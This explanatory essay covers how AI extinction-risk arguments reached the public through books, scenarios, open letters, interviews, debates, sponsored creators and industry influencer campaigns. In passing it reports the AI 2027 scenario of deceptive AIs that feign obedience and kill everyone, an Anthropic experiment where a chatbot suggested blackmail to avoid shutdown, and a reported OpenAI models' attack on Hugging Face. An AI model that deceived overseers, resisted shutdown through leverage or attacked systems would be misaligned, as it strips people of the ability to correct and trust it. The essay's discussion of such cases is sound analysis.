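*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* supports Eliezer Yudkowsky on nuclear weapons, since he wrote only of running a risk of nuclear exchange. But critics correctly understood that he wanted to attack even countries that had never agreed to anything. One participant in an online discussion of the article objected that this went well beyond enforcing a treaty. Another replied that a country openly building biological weapons could also expect retaliation, whether or not it had signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first.

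A third participant thought that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. The disagreement also depends on how much the plan would reduce that chance and how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose that it cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, but added five percentage points to the risk of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Counting only expected deaths, it would save 10% of humanity and kill 2.5%. Someone who starts at 20% and still rejects the plan must think that the strikes would reduce the risk of extinction by much less than this or make nuclear war much more likely. Both views are reasonable if the strikes are on China, the case this participant had in mind.

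The day after the article appeared, a reporter asked about it and the pause letter at a White House press briefing. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, identifies him as Peter Doocy of Fox News. According to the official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy described the letter's signatories as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" and asked whether the administration would regulate AI as they wished. He then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's employer, as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". She and others laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. She answered both questions in essentially the same way,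 saying that the administration had a "comprehensive process" in place.

Doocy didn't mention Yudkowsky's name, the moratorium's terms or the airstrikes. The quotation spread because it was short and shocking. It brought Yudkowsky press attention, but there was no sign that it gave him standing with the administration. Business Insider ran a story about him, and people in the online discussion noticed that Jeff Bezos had started following him on Twitter.

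Some of those participants feared that the article would put ordinary readers off. One of them tested this by sending it to four friends who had nothing to do with AI. The first didn't see why AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts considered it a real possibility, it made sense to slow down drastically. Another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends of one person are not a representative sample of TIME's readers, but their reactions suggest that people can accept a warning while disliking its tone.

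### From the article to a bestseller

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose the goals a modern AI system ends up with, because training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, and that training favours systems that pursue goals effectively. In their view, a superintelligence would almost certainly want something other than human welfare, would need resources that people also need, and would win any conflict, much as a strong chess program beats any human player. They still propose stopping large-scale development everywhere.

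The book came out on 16 September 2025 and reached number seven on The New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight on its hardcover nonfiction list, according to the online discussion *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The newspaper ranks books by recent sales but doesn't publish totals, so we can't tell from these rankings how many people bought or read the book. One participant in the discussion wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews.

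The book's supporters were unusually varied. MIRI (2025) listed interviews with CNN, ABC, NPR and others, and praise from the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Their praise shows that the book could reach very different audiences, but most of them have no expertise in AI, so it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

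Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear but its conclusions "hard to swallow", and thought that anyone who cared about the future should read it. New Scientist called it readable but "fatally flawed". In The Atlantic, Adam Becker wrote that the authors were earnest, not grifters, but "just wrong", and that they had not made a scientific case. Gary Marcus, who worries about AI but much less than they do, advised readers of The Times Literary Supplement to be extremely skeptical of the book. None of these four objected that the authors lacked credentials.

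In *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's reviewer complained that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retells a story that Yudkowsky and others had worked out online, mostly between 2005 and 2008. Researchers who build and test language models might expect a 2025 book to engage more with what has happened in AI since then. But most people who bought the book had never read those posts, so material that was stale to specialists could still be new and urgent to them.

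The repetition is also useful to MIRI. The writer of Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, who had been awarding grants for AI safety, once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with more polished staff or with Hinton as a "celebrity spokesperson". MIRI answered "moral clarity". The reviewer described most people in AI safety, including himself, as uncertain and confused. An author who makes the same alarming claim for twenty years is easy to recognise, and donors who agree with it know what they are funding. In December 2025, in its first fundraiser for six years, MIRI asked for $6 million and cited the book as evidence that its mission was going well.

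The book also reached Congress, where Representative Brad Sherman held it up in January 2026, according to a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) on the first anniversary of its publication.

### Long essays and the people who read them

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until April 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness* online, a series of essays of about 165 pages. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in training methods, and argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He thought such systems could then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence. He expected the US government to take charge before then, and warned that the labs were failing to protect their secrets from China.

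At 165 pages, Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" was hard to turn into a question at a press briefing, but an official or investor who wanted to understand the argument could check it step by step. He soon used the reputation it brought him to start an investment fund of the same name, which had raised more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. The fund makes money if his forecast is roughly right, so starting it is some evidence that he believes the forecast. The fund also gives him a reason to want others to believe it, because their enthusiasm raises the price of shares the fund already owns. Neither fact helps much in judging the essay, since he wrote it before he had investors' money to manage.

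*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a story about the same subject. It describes the near future in dated instalments, with a fictional American AI company, a Chinese rival and a US president who has to react to both. Kokotajlo explained the plot to the columnist Ross Douthat, who published the conversation as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). In his summary, AI systems become good enough to replace software engineers in early 2027. The company then uses them to automate the rest of AI research, and progress speeds up until, within about a year, AI is better than the best humans at everything.

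In the story, researchers find signs in the third quarter of 2027 that the company's AIs are deceiving them. The company can choose a quick fix or a thorough one, and each choice leads to a different ending. After the quick fix, an AI that only appears obedient helps run an arms race with China and eventually kills everyone.

The format exposes assumptions that authors can easily leave vague in an ordinary essay. For example, Kokotajlo had to decide how long superintelligent AI would take to fill the world with robots, and Douthat could then dispute a specific number. Douthat guessed five to ten years after the AI had worked out the best design, because someone still has to find land and organise supplies. Kokotajlo thought it would go much faster, because he expected governments to remove such obstacles for fear of China.

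A vivid story can also make its authors seem more certain than they are. A reader may find every step convincing, but if there are six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a 26% chance of happening (0.8⁶). Kokotajlo told Douthat that the future was very hard to predict, that AI 2027 was one scenario among many, and that he already thought 2028 more likely than 2027. But 2027 is still the year in the title, and few people who hear only the title will learn of these caveats.

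Readers had some reason to take the authors seriously as forecasters. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a similar year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 that got a good deal right, including the rise of chatbots and American restrictions on exporting chips. His co-author Eli Lifland belonged to a team that had won forecasting competitions. Neither they nor anyone else has a record of forecasting superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, though this does not show that he agreed with it.

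By November 2026 people could compare the early part of the scenario with events. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as it does in the scenario around March 2027. If that is right, the scenario was too conservative about the step that many readers had found hardest to believe.

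*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh 2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible and might have bad goals, but objects that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only a few vague paragraphs to how everyone dies. Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that an AI could hardly prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. Faster automation of research doesn't address that objection, so the forecast's success so far supports the first half of *AI 2027* much more than the ending.

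### Shumer's post on X

Matt Shumer had far less standing than Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo when he posted a 5,000-word essay on X in February 2026. It had more than 55 million views within 24 hours (Kahn, 2026, *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*). Shumer addressed the essay to his friends and family, and wrote about jobs rather than extinction. After OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model on 5 February, he said that AI could now do his technical work better than he could. He thought the same would happen in law, finance, medicine and other office work, probably sooner than the one to five years people in the industry predicted.

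Fortune published an adapted version of the post, then two articles attacking it. In one of them Kahn, the magazine's AI editor, argued that programming is a special case. A computer can run a program and test whether it works, so companies can train coding systems automatically on huge numbers of examples, but no such test exists for a legal brief or a marketing campaign. Even experts often disagree about what counts as good work, and in OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Kahn had himself predicted in a book that AI would transform office work by 2029, and he thought Shumer might be right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed.

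Gary Marcus told Kahn that Shumer's post was "weaponized hype". Shumer had cited tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, without mentioning that METR counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Few businesses want software that fails that often. Marcus was describing the models of February 2026, and coding systems have improved a great deal since. Kahn's point about fields without automatic tests has held up better, because it concerns how companies can train a system and check its work.

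Shumer also had a commercial interest in convincing people that they had to start using AI at once, because he ran OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing tools. Marcus pointed out that Shumer had exaggerated before, when he announced a model he had trained himself. Shumer had apologised for that announcement in 2024 and said he had got ahead of himself. His commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't show whether they are true.

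Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, objected mainly to the tone of Shumer's piece. Shumer had opened by comparing the moment with the early days of Covid, and they thought anyone who starts with a pandemic must know it will frighten people. They noted that he had since said he did not mean to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier also had a stake in how the public felt, since both work with the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, and they complained that fear was pushing legislators to restrict AI.

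Shumer's post shows that an author now has little need of a newspaper to reach people. Yudkowsky needed TIME to introduce him, but Shumer found his audience first, and Fortune then wanted a version of the text because so many people had seen it. However, no editor checked the original before it spread. By the time Kahn's corrections appeared, 50 million or more people could have seen the claims, and probably only a small fraction of them saw the reply.

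### Four open letters

Four open letters asked for quite different things, from a pause to a general statement of concern.

| Date and organiser | Text in brief | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 1,125 people at first, later over 30,000, including Musk, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | wide publicity, but no pause |
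| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | hundreds of experts and public figures, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | no specific measure; people still cite it as proof of expert concern |
| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | over 100,000 people, including Hinton, Bannon, Prince Harry and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice | no ban |
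| July 2026, employees of frontier labs | the US government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development | over 1,100 employees | heads of three labs spoke of pacing in September |

The pause letter asked for a six-month pause, a demand that anyone could check, and six months later the labs had clearly not met it. Signing did not stop people from competing either. Musk, who signed, had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in the month the letter was published. But the letter did bring the subject to the White House briefing, and it gave Yudkowsky the occasion for his article, which made news by saying that six months was too short.

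Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a small research organisation in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which is a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

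Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public list of names can create common knowledge without giving anyone new evidence about AI, and so set off a preference cascade like the one among Anthropic's staff. After May 2023, a scientist who spoke of extinction could point out that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs had already done so.

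### Why a short text can attract more signatories

A signatory to an open letter has to be willing to defend everything in it. If someone sympathetic to the cause has a 90% chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, they will sign a letter with one claim 90% of the time but a letter with ten claims only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). In practice, someone who accepts one claim is more likely to accept the next, so the share who sign falls more slowly, but each added claim can only lose signatories. Adding claims also makes each signature more informative, because it shows that the signatory agrees with more things.

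The pause letter was several hundred words long and gathered far more names than the one-sentence statement, but the totals are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures from the general public, while the Center for AI Safety wanted experts and well-known people. Who signed is more informative than how many. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the statement, which required nothing of them, after not signing the pause letter, which would have required them to stop their most important work.

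Yudkowsky also signed it. Two months earlier he had refused to sign the pause letter because it called for too little, yet this statement called for no particular action. His choices were consistent, because signing a request for a six-month pause might have implied that six months would be enough, whereas signing the statement implied nothing about the remedy. Altman could read it as support for careful development, and Yudkowsky could read it as a first step towards shutting that development down.

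Who signs an open letter depends more on what signatories have to accept than on its length. The October 2025 statement has only 30 words, eight more than the one on extinction, but it calls for a prohibition, and the heads of the frontier labs did not sign it. Bannon and Rice, who had served presidents of opposite parties, could both support it, as could Prince Harry, because none of them was building superintelligence and a ban would require them to give up little. Their signatures suggested to politicians that the issue was not partisan, but added nothing to the scientific case, which still depended on signatories such as Hinton and Bengio.

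People later used the 2023 statement to support much stronger claims. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with the statement, describing it as a warning from hundreds of "AI luminaries" that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, and then introduces Yudkowsky and Soares as two of the signatories. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI text for newcomers, notes that the three most cited living AI scientists signed the statement, then states its own view that extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

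Both uses are accurate about who signed, but a hurried reader could conclude that Hinton or Altman agrees with MIRI. The statement gives no probability, and Hinton's usual figure of 10–20% is far from "everyone dies". So a vague text may commit signatories to very little while lending their standing to people they strongly disagree with. They can object, but hardly anyone who reads a book's description will also read a signatory's explanation of what he meant.

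The July 2026 letter was different because its signatories were close to the work they wanted to slow down. According to Lichtenberg, it drew a much weaker immediate political response than Coxon's resignation did two months later. Its use of the word "pace" may have had a more lasting influence. On 12 September, the programmer Ronacher (2026) noted in *P(doom)* that Amodei had just published an essay on pacing the frontier, and that Altman and Musk had said they wanted to pace too. Ronacher did not mention the July letter, and Coxon's warning had already put all three under pressure, so the shared word is only weak evidence that the employees had influenced them. The evidence would be stronger if one of the three had cited the letter or adopted a specific measure from it.

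The word "pacing" also has some of the advantages of a short statement, because it doesn't specify a speed and people with different proposals can use it. Amodei used it for a proposal that would let training continue, while Jurkovic wants "aggressive pacing or a pause" within six to twelve months.

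## Interviews, online video and sponsored creators

A guest has less control over an interview than a writer has over an essay, because somebody else picks the questions and an editor may choose which answers to keep. The guest also has to talk about human extinction in ordinary speech to people who may never have thought about it. But interviews and videos can reach people who would never read a 165-page essay, and both the groups that warn about AI and the industry groups that oppose them now pay to reach those viewers.

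### Television, podcasts and clips

On 8 October 2023 the American news programme 60 Minutes broadcast a 13-minute segment with Geoffrey Hinton, available online as CBS's *AI “might take over” one day if it isn’t developed responsibly* (2023). A segment that short needs a guest whom viewers will accept as an authority after a one-line introduction and who can answer in a sentence or two. Hinton answered "No" when the interviewer, Scott Pelley, began by asking "Does humanity know what it's doing?"

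Pelley went on to ask the questions a sensible layman would ask. *It Has a Mind of its Own* reproduces an exchange from the CBS transcript in which he asked how nobody could know exactly how AI works when people had designed it. Hinton replied that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm works on data, he said, it produces complicated networks that do things well, though nobody really understands how. His answer is clear and takes less than a minute, but it doesn't cover whether such networks are likely to become dangerous, which would take much longer to argue.

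Nobody in the studio disagreed with Hinton when *60 Minutes* interviewed him. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus supplied the missing disagreement by annotating the transcript as if he had been in the room. He thought Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake, and brave to speak out. Probably very few of the broadcast's viewers read the annotations.

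Hinton's appearance on 60 Minutes probably drew between seven and nine million viewers. The program averaged 8.87 million in the season that ended in May 2023, according to Next Season TV's *“60 MINUTES” CONTINUES ITS REIGN AS TELEVISION’S #1 NEWS PROGRAM* (2023), and Adweek reported 7.3 million for the Sunday after his appearance. If eight million people watched the whole segment, they spent a total of about 104 million minutes on it. By comparison, in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (September 2025), Marcus Abramovitch estimated that all the videos by Robert Miles, perhaps the best-known YouTuber on AI safety, had drawn about 32 million viewer-minutes in around ten years.

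Guests on a specialist podcast need different abilities. Dwarkesh Patel talks to researchers and company heads, often for two hours or more, and asks follow-up questions that assume a lot of knowledge. He published a conversation with Leopold Aschenbrenner, more than four hours long, on the day Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, and one with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander on the day they released their scenario. Guests have time to explain a model, qualify a forecast and concede a point, but those who have only a striking sentence will run out of material.

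Abramovitch left Patel out of a comparison of AI safety channels because few of Patel's episodes are about safety and nobody mentioned him when asked to name AI safety YouTubers. A colleague had argued for including him because his audience includes important people. For a speaker who wants standing with researchers, investors and officials, the size of Patel's audience may matter less than who is in it.

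The Diary of a CEO, hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, also features long interviews but aims at a general audience. Hinton appeared in June 2025 and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in September. Bartlett spends more time than Patel on what viewers should do with their lives. When he asked about careers, Hinton suggested training as a plumber. Hinton's episode was titled "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", although he puts the chance of extinction at 10–20% and thinks people may still find a way to keep control. Millions of people have opened the video on YouTube, and many more must have seen only the title.

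An interview clip lasts about a minute or less, and the person who cuts it may never have spoken to the guest. In the funding request *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel*, a creator asked for $40,000 to spend 20 weeks cutting up interviews with Hinton, Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He planned to post each clip soon after the interview appeared, so that TikTok's algorithm would promote it. Clips mostly benefit people who are already famous, because their interviews are the ones worth cutting.

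A speaker can also lose a job over clips. John Sherman, a former television producer who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky's article in TIME, joined the Center for AI Safety as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, the Center parted with him, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the labs and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down once it understood the risk.

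Newspapers quote people rather than interview them at length, and researchers can count whom they quote. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that industry led British coverage of AI. That was four years before ChatGPT, when most stories about AI were still about products. Counting sources by employer would now be harder to interpret, because some industry sources, including Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger, have warned that AI could go catastrophically wrong, so a newspaper could quote mostly company employees and still alarm its readers.

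### The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto hosted a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Dialogues, *Munk Dialogue with AI Debaters*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Because a debate needs equal teams, a view would get half the time even if only one researcher in fifty held it.

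Bengio said he had long believed that superhuman AI was far away, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. Tegmark argued that nobody could rule out the danger, and kept asking his opponents for probabilities. LeCun agreed that machines would one day be smarter than people, but said nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous one without a way to control it. Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off, called the fears "ungrounded speculation", and said they drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

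LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side for reasons that don't fit together well. He expected superhuman AI and trusted engineers to control it, while she saw no good reason to expect it soon. A vote against the motion could reflect either view. The motion also set no threshold, so a listener who put the risk at 5% could honestly have voted either way.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. That leaves 64% in favour, so only about a third of the audience sided with the winners. But Global Nerdy reported a swing of 4%, and one viewer reported that the video showed support falling to 61%.

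The voting system failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the final votes by email. People who attended did not know how many others had replied. A difference in reply rates between the two sides could alone explain the swing. Suppose that 1,340 of 2,000 people supported the motion, 660 opposed it, and nobody changed their mind. If half of the supporters and 57% of the opponents answered the email, there would be 670 votes for and 376 against, which is 64% to 36%. Opponents would only have had to be slightly keener to vote, perhaps because they thought their side had done well.

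Even if everyone had voted, a small swing against the majority would be likely, because the larger side has more people to lose. If a fraction *s* of each side switches, support falls from 67% to 67 − 34*s* per cent, so it would fall three points if about 9% of each side switched. In that case the two teams would have been equally persuasive, since each would have converted the same share of the people who disagreed with it.

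The three-point shift is a net change, so it is risky to say, as Munk Debates (2023) did in a notice a few days later, that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. If 9% of each side switched, as in the same calculation, about 6% of the audience would have moved one way and 3% the other. About 9% of the audience would then have changed their minds, three times the reported figure.

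The way organisers count votes can affect how likely large swings are. VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* reports that in an earlier debate on whether to distrust the promises of AI, 30% of the audience began in favour, 41% against and 29% undecided. A team could gain up to 29 points by winning over the undecided, without converting any opponents. In Toronto the undecided had to pick a side at the start, and someone who had picked almost at random could easily switch two hours later.

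Even an accurate count would only have measured which team was more persuasive to one audience on one evening. Settling the disagreement would require technical research on what AI systems can do and how people might control them, which the speakers had little time to discuss. Liron Shapira's online show Doom Debates gives each guest more time. The show asks for donations, and one of the endorsements in its *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* comes from a viewer who generally dislikes debates but thinks that guests such as Tegmark make this show work.

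### How safety groups pay for an audience

For most of the past decade, donors worried about AI funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how some groups then turned to people who already had large audiences. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video it paid another YouTuber to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow got 1.8 million.

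SciShow's Hank Green did not endorse ControlAI. He told the newspaper that he takes all the points of view seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His viewers heard a warning that he only half believed, from a presenter they trusted on other subjects. He said he wanted to expose them to a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews he had done with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI companies' hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

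The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by then, and referred on its application form to spending $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, which Akshyae Singh co-founded, brought about a dozen experienced creators to the San Francisco Bay Area for eight weeks. At least 60% of what they posted in that time had to be about AI's effects on society, including its effects on jobs. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly makes videos about work, and about 70% of her audience are women.

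In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, Frame counted more than 260 videos and other pieces, with an estimated seven million views. That is an average of about 27,000 views each, though a few successes usually account for most of such a total. Frame also reports that 60% of the fellows later received money or contracts from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and similar groups. Such funding helps creators keep working when they would otherwise have had to stop, but it also gives them a financial reason to stay worried about AI.

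In July 2026 nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, moved into a conference centre in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, paid part of the cost. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, participants lived there free but had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The organisers insisted the videos need not be about AI. They hoped some creators would become popular and later talk about AI's risks because they had come to care about them.

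Most of the participants never went viral, but one, already an experienced science communicator, got more than six million views for a video disputing common claims about how much water data centres use. Another, who had over 1.3 million followers for her hair and fashion videos, began posting about the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and never saw one arguing against taking extinction seriously, although an organiser had said he would encourage such videos too. Nobody needed to script the videos, because the participants lived for a month among people who believed in the danger and whom many of them admired.

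Jeffrey Ladish has become prominent through this kind of work, though he was not well known as a scientist. He left a security job at Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems might evade human control. He later decided that the field had plenty of research but too few people to explain it. He appeared in a widely shared video with Sanders about superhuman AI, and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, though this is weak evidence of how many people saw the film.

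Ladish told the Frame fellows that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He had practised on strangers in bars and airports, and found that they wanted to hear more when he said "I think we might all die". Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the fellows about a video that flopped at first, on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. If the new title caused the increase, he has good reason to pick the most frightening accurate detail again, and his viewers will get a darker picture than readers of the paper.

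### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch wanted to let donors compare such projects, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes. He multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share people watch, which he estimated at 33% after talking to creators. He multiplied this by three ratings. The first is how influential the audience is, where an average person counts as 1. The second is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average Robert Miles video. The third is how far the rater agrees with that message, from −1 to 1. He then divided by the cost, including the value of unpaid work, to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

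| Way of getting attention | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels on YouTube | 150–300 | yes |
| Robert Miles's channel | about 32 | no |
| Paying people an average world wage to watch | 10 | no |
| Advertising on YouTube | about 8 | no |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 | no |

The first row looks about 20 to 40 times better than advertising, but most of the advantage may come from the ratings. Abramovitch roughly estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million, which works out at 32 minutes per dollar, four times as many as an advertisement. He rated Miles's audience at 12, which raises the figure to about 380 before any discount for the message. He had asked about 50 people for their favourite AI safety creators. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch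 had met most of the 50 around AI safety gatherings in San Francisco, so they were especially likely to know and admire Miles.

Spending varies widely. Spartz put the cost of all his videos at $200,000, half of it for his own time. The animation channel Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others together. The careers charity 80,000 Hours spent $126,000 on a single video for its channel AI in Context. That video had reached six million views, at about two cents a view, when the channel's next one was announced in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*.

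The creator who had asked for money to make TikTok clips said that Abramovitch's viewing figures for his channel were about ten times too low and that he had received $8,000, not $24,000. His corrections raised his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch was willing to correct the viewing data but raised the cost to $26,000, because he counted 13 weeks of work, most of them unpaid. He argued that otherwise anyone could look cheap for a while by not paying themselves. The creator also pointed out that people watched on average only 12% of his most popular podcasts, so the 33% assumption could make long interviews look nearly three times as cost-effective as they are.

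Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* drew on such estimates to promise donors about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. It proposed paying 20 people to make videos for three months, but an average from successful channels is a poor guide to what newcomers would achieve.

Percy objected that Abramovitch had measured cost and watching time, not effectiveness. *Stop chasing views* makes a similar point with a formula in which impact equals the number of views times the impact of each view. A video that changes nobody's behaviour has no impact, however many people watch it. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* gives an example of a small video that did change behaviour. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations showed viewers how to email their representatives about AI in 17 seconds, using ControlAI's tool. At most 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for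 every 40 views. Viewers of a small channel on the subject are probably much more willing to act than people who came to SciShow for something else. The number of emails does not show whether they influenced anyone.

### Industry campaigns

Supporters of the industry have more money for this. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), says it has received $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A related non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, so critics call it a "dark-money" group.

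WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, from May 2026, describes how Build American AI recruited lifestyle influencers. On 1 April one of them, Melissa Strahle, told her 1.4 million Instagram followers that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that America needed to invest in its own AI. She labelled the post as an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. In the campaign's next phase, a marketing agency offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The agency had also approached the journalist who wrote the story.

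The sample text for creators included the words "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". A creator who used the line would be presenting a campaign's words as her own discovery. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that the group was taking its message to the broadest possible audience and that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) attributes the money to the companies themselves. OpenAI and the software company Palantir denied funding either group, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*, which cites WIRED's report. The denials are compatible with the super PAC's account of its supporters, because Brockman can give his own money without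 OpenAI giving any.

By the end of August, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The Future of Life Institute could fund creators at its planned rate of $100,000 a month for over 40 years with $50 million, though Build American AI's money also has to pay for ordinary advertisements and research.

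In November 2026 the Midas Project, an advocacy group that criticises AI companies, published an investigation of a less visible campaign. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had linked to at least two dozen articles or other pages about AI. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, and some attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the articles favoured caution about AI.

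The evidence comes from the links, which usually sent readers, too quickly for them to notice, through an intermediate address that recorded the influencer and campaign that had brought them. Some of the final addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators according to how many people click or sign up, declined to comment. Model Republic found only one post that was disclosed as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

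This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, and reasonable evidence that it paid the people who posted. It doesn't show who paid Urban Legend. An article that helps Nvidia could come from Nvidia, from a group that shares its interests or from politicians who support the sales. Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid, but *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) states this as fact in its headline.

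AI companies also openly pay creators to advertise products, and these deals are worth much more per creator. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* mentions some creators who refuse, including Jack Lepiarz, who has more than seven million followers.

Each side accuses the other of faking popular support. When applications for Plz Don't Kill Us opened, the investor Marc Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". His own firm had just finished an eight-week fellowship for content creators in San Francisco. One of the bootcamp's participants, asked about the charge of manufacturing a grassroots movement, said it fitted "the technical definition. Like, sure". Payment alone doesn't make a creator insincere, since some of these people would have said the same things unpaid.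 But viewers can take the payment into account only if the creator discloses it, and a label such as "ad" helps little unless it names the payer.

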